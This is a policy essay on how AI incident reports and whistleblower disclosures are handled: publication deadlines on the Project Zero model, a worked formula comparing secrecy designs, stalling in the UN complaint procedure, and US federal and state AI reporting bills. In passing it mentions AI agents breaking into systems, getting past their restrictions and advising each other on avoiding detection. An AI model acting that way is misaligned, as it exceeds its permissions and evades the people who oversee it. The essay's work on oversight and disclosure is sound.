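Project Zero said in early 2020 that vendors met its 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, and that some vendors had once left flaws unfixed for more than six months. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. In 2021, vendors needed the grace period after the deadline for 14% of flaws, and only one flaw remained unfixed when that period ended.

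Project Zero collects and publishes these figures itself, and it deals mainly with large companies, such as Apple and Microsoft, that have teams to fix flaws. Other factors, such as better tools and more attacks, may also have made them faster. Still, 90 days was evidently achievable, and the prospect of publication very likely helped.

The practice depends on the company being unable to fire the people who report on it, and insiders don't have that protection. Project Zero's researchers work for Google, so another company can't fire them for reporting flaws in its products. They can put their names on a report and publish when they said they would.

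### What a deadline can safely publish about AI

A software flaw can usually be fixed, and its details are fairly harmless once most people have installed the fix. The same is true of some AI hazards. For example, Services Australia could close the hole in its portal, and the public could then safely learn how the agent got in.

Other hazards have no fix that a developer can install in 90 days. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the prompts that draw out this help might also work on next year's models or a rival's. A fixed deadline for publishing every detail would be reckless in such cases, but the public could still learn that the hazard exists, which developer found it and whether the model is in use.

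If a published report quotes agents' advice to each other on avoiding detection, a future model might learn from it, because developers train new models on text from the internet. The messages on the German wiki included such advice, though they were already public. The risk is speculative, but a receiving body could avoid it by describing such messages instead of printing them.

| Information | When to publish it |
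|---|---|
| That an incident happened, roughly when, and whether the danger has ended | At the deadline |
| What the receiving body did, or that it did nothing | At the deadline |
| How an agent got past its restrictions | After the fix; if there is no fix by the deadline, say only that the flaw is still open |
| Model designs, and instructions that would help someone cause harm | No fixed date; share them privately with governments and developers that need them |
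| The reporter's identity, and details that point to her | Never without her consent |

The last row matters most to insiders. A deadline should end secrecy about the danger but not about who reported it, because a company can punish an insider years later or warn her next employer about her. A receiving body should therefore work out in advance what it can publish without identifying her, and show her the draft if it can.

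Project Zero's early notice would be a bad idea for the same reason. If California announced the report about the engineer's company a week after she sent it, managers would start looking for her before the state had secured any evidence. An office could safely use early notices for developers' own reports, where there is no insider to protect.

Developers will often have plausible reasons for needing a deadline extended, but they shouldn't be the ones to judge those reasons. An official outside the team handling the case could allow one short extension and publicly disclose it. Under looser rules, repeated extensions could keep a case secret permanently, which would help anyone who wanted to delay it deliberately.

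### Comparing three designs

A publication deadline could scare off some reporters while making the office act faster. A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how to weigh these effects. It multiplies the chance that someone reports a danger by the chance that anyone acts on the report, then reduces the result for the time lost:

value = chance of a report × chance of action × 2^(−days/half-life)

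The half-life is the number of days it takes for the chance of preventing the harm to fall by half. If it is 60 days, action on day 60 is half as likely to prevent the harm as action on the first day, and action on day 120 is a quarter as likely.

Suppose that under permanent secrecy, half of the people who see a danger report it, but the office takes 180 days to act because nobody is watching. If secrecy ends after 90 days instead, the office acts by day 90, but a few of the people who would have reported are scared off. If reports become public immediately, the office acts quickly, but most of those people are scared off.

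| | Chance of a report | Chance of action | Days to action | Value, 60-day half-life | Value, 720-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permanent secrecy** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 180 | 0.038 | **0.252** |
| **90-day limit** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 90 | **0.085** | 0.220 |
| **Immediate publicity** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 15 | 0.067 | 0.079 |

If the chance to prevent harm halves every 60 days, permanent secrecy ranks last. It attracts the most reports, but no one acts on them for 180 days, and by then seven-eighths of the chance is gone. The 90-day limit loses about two-thirds of the chance but still attracts four times as many reports as immediate publicity. If the chance halves every 720 days, waiting 180 days loses only about 16% of it, so permanent secrecy ranks first.

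On these figures, immediate publicity is best when the half-life is shorter than about 47 days, permanent secrecy is best when it is longer than about 280, and the 90-day limit is best in between. A flaw in how a company tests all its models might last for years, which would make permanent secrecy best. The engineer's case has a short half-life, so immediate publicity is best. If that half-life is 21 days, half the time left in the run, immediate publicity scores 0.049 and the 90-day limit scores 0.012.

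But publicity scores well there only because it is quick. A confidential office that acted within 15 days would score 0.252 with a 60-day half-life, almost three times the score of the best design in the table. For the engineer it would score 0.183. Permanent secrecy scores badly because the example assumes that a secret office is slow, but a confidential office could act quickly. For urgent cases, it could borrow Project Zero's seven-day rule. It would then have to question the developer within a week of a credible report about a run in progress, or record why it had not.

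The calculation also shows why an office should fix its rules before any reports arrive. Once the engineer has reported, only the chance of action and the time lost still matter, and immediate publicity does better on both than the other two designs at either half-life. An office that considered only the current case would therefore be tempted to publish every time, and the next engineer would notice and stay silent.

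Nobody knows the real values of these inputs. The biggest gap is the chance of a report, since no survey has measured how many AI insiders would report under each design. Small changes in this input can change which design does best. With a 60-day half-life, immediate publicity would do better than the 90-day limit if 13% of insiders were willing to report publicly instead of 10%. The chance of action is unknown because the receiving bodies have published no outcomes. A little more is known about the time to action. It was five days in the Medicare case, but there a developer reported to the victim, and an office checking an insider's claim would probably need longer.

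The half-life differs from case to case, and an office has to estimate it from the report. The formula also leaves out the harm publicity can do by teaching attackers or damaging a company over a false report. Including that harm would count mostly against immediate publicity and hardly at all against a fast confidential office.

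## How confidential complaints are stalled for political reasons

OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare and German wiki incidents, partly because it was slow to notice what its agents had done. Delay can also be deliberate. *Stalling* is delay that serves the interest of someone able to cause it, and it is easy to hide in a confidential channel because few people can see that a case has stopped progressing. The best-documented example is a United Nations procedure for human rights complaints, which has run for more than 50 years. Any of the governments that make its final decisions may be the subject of the next complaint.

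### How the UN procedure works

The UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, runs the procedure. Many people still call it the "1503 procedure", after the 1970 resolution that created it under the Council's predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights. It deals with patterns of gross violations, such as widespread torture, and can't compensate individual victims.

The Council's current rules, Resolution 5/1 of 2007, keep the procedure confidential in order to improve cooperation with the accused state. The resolution and FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, describe these stages:

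| Stage | Who decides | What they can do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screening** | The chair of the Working Group on Communications, with UN staff | Reject anonymous or plainly unfounded complaints | None |
| **Working Group on Communications** | Five independent experts | Ask the state for a reply, judge the evidence, and pass the case on or drop it | The state should reply within three months but can ask for longer |
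| **Working Group on Situations** | Five representatives of Council member states, one from each region | Dismiss the case, hold it until the next session or report it to the Council | The group meets twice a year |
| **Human Rights Council** | The 47 member states | Choose one of five outcomes | In principle, 24 months from when the state receives the complaint |

The Council can drop the case, ask the state for more information, appoint an independent expert to monitor the state, recommend that the UN give it technical help, or move the case into public session.

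The members of the Working Group on Situations are supposed to act in a personal capacity, but they are typically diplomats whose governments have allies to protect. If they can't agree, a simple majority decides, so three members can stop a case that the experts found convincing.

An accused state can also gain time by asking for an extension or by sending an incomplete answer that gives the working group a reason to wait for the next session. The 24-month limit applies only "in principle", and only to the period before the Council considers the case. After that, the Council must look at the case at least once a year but can keep it under review indefinitely.

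### How Argentina's government used the procedure

Argentina's military seized power in March 1976 and ruled until December 1983. Its forces abducted and killed thousands of people and denied holding them. Relatives and human rights groups complained to the UN.

Under the 1970 resolution, the UN kept everything about a case confidential until the Commission decided to make recommendations to its parent body. A government under review could therefore object when anyone tried to discuss the same facts in open session. Iain Guest, a journalist who covered the UN in Geneva, describes in *Behind the Disappearances* (1990) how Argentina's ambassador, Gabriel Martínez, used the confidential procedure to keep the disappearances out of public debate. The junta benefited while its case was unresolved, because diplomats had a reason not to discuss it elsewhere.

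In 1980 the Commission got around this by setting up a working group on disappearances worldwide, which could take up Argentine cases without a vote to single out Argentina. By then the junta had been in power for almost four years, and most of the disappearances had already happened.

The International Commission of Jurists' *Establishing a Complaint Procedure in the Human Rights Council* (2006) also treats Argentina as evidence of political bias, though it places the case in the 1980s. Its second example is from 1998, when the UN Commission on Human Rights ended its debate on Peru at the height of President Fujimori's authoritarian rule. It says secrecy discredited the procedure by allowing outcomes "based more on political than human rights considerations".

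The jurists also blame the procedure's membership. With a few exceptions, experts did not step aside when their own country came up. Some sat in their government's delegation when the Commission considered the same case at the next stage.

They contrast Argentina with Chile, whose dictatorship under General Pinochet the Commission examined in public, with better results. But the two countries also differed in their relations with the Soviet Union, which was hostile to Pinochet but bought Argentine grain and helped protect the junta at the UN. Argentina might therefore have escaped serious action in an open procedure too. Secrecy still made the junta easier to protect, because its allies didn't have to defend the disappearances in front of journalists and the victims' families.

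### The defence of the UN procedure

The jurists want to replace the procedure but accept that it had some value. It allows complaints about any UN member state, including one that has ratified no human rights treaty, so for some victims it was the only route to the UN. The jurists also say it worked relatively well in some cases in the 1970s and 1980s.

Defenders add that a government that would become more defiant if accused publicly may admit a problem or accept outside help in private. Other parts of the UN usually rely on public criticism, so a confidential procedure might reach governments that have stopped responding to such criticism. Other UN bodies have copied the procedure for their own confidential inquiries. It also protects complainants, who can ask the UN not to give their names to the state.

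FIDH says it is difficult to judge whether the procedure is effective, because the Council keeps most of its measures secret. Between 1974 and 2000 the Commission examined complaints about 78 countries and acted on only a small number, according to the jurists, who call the procedure a "black hole". In October 2025 a country situation reached the full Council for the first time since 2014. During those 11 years the working groups may have resolved cases quietly, received weak complaints or protected friendly governments, but outsiders can't tell which.

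A government also has little reason to cooperate privately beyond answering letters if the Council never makes a case public. Under the current rules, the Working Group on Situations can recommend a public meeting, particularly when a state shows a "manifest and unequivocal lack of cooperation". But that standard is hard to meet, and a state can avoid meeting it by cooperating a little.

In 2006 the jurists proposed instead that independent experts assess the facts and eventually publish their report, and that governments vote in public on what to do only after that. Governments would keep the final decision but could no longer suppress the evidence. The Council adopted some milder changes, such as keeping complainants informed, but left government representatives between the experts and the Council.

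### Four tests for a confidential channel

The UN's experience suggests four questions to ask about any confidential channel:

- **Do interested parties decide whether a case advances?** At the UN, governments do.
- **Can partial cooperation buy time?** At the UN, an incomplete reply can delay a case for months and avert a public meeting.
- **Does a confidential case block public discussion?** It did for Argentina.
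- **Does anything force an end?** The UN has a target date for considering a case but none for resolving it.

The four tests measure how easily someone could stall a case, so a channel can do badly on all of them even if no one has abused it. The bodies that receive AI reports have mixed results.

| | EU AI Office | California and New York attorneys general | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interested parties decide?** | No developer has a vote; the office is part of the European Commission | No developer has a vote; voters elect both attorneys general | No developer has a vote; the governor appoints the director |
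| **Partial cooperation buys time?** | Yes, through talks before formal demands | Yes, until the office goes to court | Yes, because a developer need not update its first report |
| **Confidential case blocks discussion?** | No | No | No, but the reports are exempt from public records law |
| **Anything forces an end?** | Feedback deadlines that the office set for itself | Nothing for a single report; yearly summary in California from 2027 | Nothing for a single report; yearly totals from 2027 |

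The AI Office seems most exposed to delay when a developer cooperates only partly. The AI Act lets the office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it formally demands information. If the office later finds a serious risk, the developer can offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. This could fix a danger faster than years of litigation over a fine. But a developer could also finish a training run while it spends six weeks discussing what the office wants to know. The office can limit this by setting an end date when it opens the talks. It can also make a formal demand early, since the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

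California's Attorney General says OpenAI stonewalled his subpoena, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, partial cooperation gained the company about seven weeks before he sued, although the lawsuit may last much longer.

Cal OES is the easiest of these bodies to stall. It can't sue a developer, and a governor who wanted to avoid a fight with a large local industry could influence its priorities. Its view that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold is poor evidence of stalling. That view was convenient for OpenAI, but the office stated it openly and had reasonable legal grounds for it.

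None of these offices can silence other people as the UN procedure did. A legislator may discuss an incident while the AI Office is examining it, and a journalist may write about it. A developer can still decline to answer questions because a regulator is "looking into the matter". An office could respond by confirming what it has asked all developers to explain, much as the UN made progress on Argentina by examining disappearances everywhere. That would give the public some information without exposing the engineer or any other source.

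No public account shows that the AI Office, either attorney general or Cal OES has held back a report about AI for political reasons. That is only slightly reassuring, because the channels are new, none of the offices has published outcomes for its insider reports, and outsiders couldn't tell a stalled report from one that staff were still checking. The public learned what had happened to Argentina's case years later, when diplomats and researchers reconstructed it. If the AI Office had stalled its first serious report this year, the person who filed it might be the only one outside the office with reason to suspect it.

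### Where the comparison with the UN fails

The Human Rights Council's members judge one another, so a diplomat who protects another country can hope for the same favour later. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have no vote on whether the California Attorney General opens a case. California officials can also compel a developer to hand over documents, a power the Council does not have over governments.

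Developers also have indirect influence, because they lobby the governments that write the laws and set the budgets of these offices. Officials may have their own reasons to delay, too. An elected attorney general may want donations, and a governor may worry that a large employer will leave the state. The Commission has to consider the United States government, which has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. These pressures don't prove that anyone has interfered with a report, but they do mean that an office doesn't pass the first test just because no developer takes part in handling reports.

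Lobbying is also easier to see than a favour a diplomat does in a closed meeting, because a company that wants weaker reporting rules has to persuade legislators, and bills leave a public record. Most of the evidence of political obstruction in AI therefore concerns channels and protections that don't exist yet.

### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has two other Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors. The sponsors argue that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from speaking to the federal government, including Congress (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

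The bill would protect disclosures about "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations", according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, such as a foreign company, steal or hack AI technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger.

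The engineer's report would fit the second definition well. Her managers responded to the break-in by loosening the agent's restrictions. She would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had failed to deal with it. She wouldn't have to find a law her managers broke or show that more than 50 people might die.

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest federal proposal. It covers reports made inside or outside the company, and it would stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation cases into private arbitration. They say a later version extends protection to contractors, but Legal 500 says the original already covers them. Contractors would need to check the final text if the bill passes.

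Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, retaliation complaints would go first to the Department of Labor, which often involves delays, and then to federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights, according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki. The bill offers whistleblowers no financial reward, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme.

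The bill would protect the person who reports a danger, but it would not give any federal office the power to stop a training run. The engineer could safely tell a federal official about the restart, but the run could still finish.

### How the bill stalled

Grassley introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and the official record shows that the Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. Grassley chairs a different committee, so he couldn't schedule a vote on the bill himself. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for it. The unofficial summary lists no progress after the day the bill was introduced.

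In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried another route, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In late November lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the bill, mostly about exports of AI chips to China. The amendment may not be in the final text, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

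Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September. This quick procedure is for measures that nobody opposes, and any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in its account of another bill. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. It is not established who objected. The Congressional Record will name the senator if Grassley made the request on the Senate floor, but someone may have objected in private if his staff asked other offices beforehand.

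According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. This does not mean Grassley's bill was one of them. The opposition to Senator John Kennedy's bill, which would require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, is better documented. Senator Rand Paul objected to it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

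Paul's objection stalled Kennedy's bill, but he gave a reason that someone could sincerely hold, and the bill might well have covered harmless software. Grassley's whistleblower bill may also have stalled for ordinary reasons, since most bills die in committee without anyone conspiring against them and Cassidy may simply have had other priorities. Showing that someone stalled it deliberately would require evidence of who held it back and what they gained, which nobody has published.

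Secrecy may have slowed AI legislation more generally. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises nine private forums that Senator Chuck Schumer organised after Hickok and Rotenberg wrote to him in June 2023. Technology executives got extraordinary access to senators, while the public and the press could not hear or question their claims. Several AI bills later failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that public hearings would have helped people understand the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The forums explain the failures only partly at most, since Kennedy's bill failed in public.

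Separate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Grassley's bill has one firm deadline, the end of this Congress in early January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new chair will run the committee that held the bill. Most legislation still needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the bill will need some Republican support, which it has had from the start.

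### Bills that would override state reporting laws

Congress could also weaken the channels states have already built. Several federal proposals would *preempt* (override) state AI laws.

A House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would freeze state AI laws for three years. It also contains whistleblower protections, so a legislator who wanted those protections might have to accept the freeze. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

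The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House, deals more directly with reporting. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers for incident reporting, audits and disclosure of risks, but would keep state rules that protect children. In November Trahan was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

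Anthropic privately circulated its own draft legislation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says it would bar states from requiring developers to report incidents, publish safety plans or get independent evaluations. The federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin harshly criticizes the draft but accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving broad powers to an administration hostile to it. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the language overriding state laws. According to Wiblin, it had so far offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches.

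In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding funds from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states.

Utah offers the clearest example of political pressure against a proposed reporting channel. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, introduced a bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died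 in the Senate. Utah's senators may have had their own doubts, but the letter is much better evidence of obstruction than a bill stalling in committee without explanation.

### Should there be one national standard?

The administration says that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back in competition with China. There is also a good practical case for a single standard. From January 2027, a developer that works nationally will face different reporting deadlines in California and New York. After an AI agent escapes, the developer's lawyers may spend the first day working out which rules apply when they should be helping engineers contain it. One federal office could hire specialists that several states would otherwise compete for, and it could learn from incidents across the country. Sending secrets to only one government office would also reduce the number of places they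 could be stolen from.

These arguments support a single reporting form and deadline, but not removing state reporting duties before a federal duty exists, as a three-year freeze alone would do. During the freeze, developers could be required to report less overall, and the state offices now building expertise might lose it.

A single national channel would also be easier to stall than separate federal and state channels. Suppose a federal office and a state office would each ignore one serious report in five for political reasons, and that they decide independently. If a developer reports only to the federal office, one serious report in five is ignored. If it reports to both, only one in 25 is ignored by both. The real benefit would be smaller because the same lobbying can influence both offices, but a president and a governor from different parties will seldom want to protect the same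 company at the same time.

Trahan's revised version would keep most of this benefit, because federal law would set a minimum and states could ask for more. Developers would still face some differences between states, but they could avoid much of the extra work if Congress required every office to accept the same basic report and let states add questions to it.

Federal preemption would also affect insiders, even if the law never mentioned them. The engineer's best protection in California depends on having a violation to report. If Congress cancelled the duty to follow a published safety framework and didn't replace it, her managers' decision to restart the run without a review might become lawful. She could then lose her protection for reporting it, although the run would be just as dangerous. Grassley's bill would fill that gap, but if preemption passed first, she could go months or years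 with neither a state violation to report nor a federal right to report the danger.
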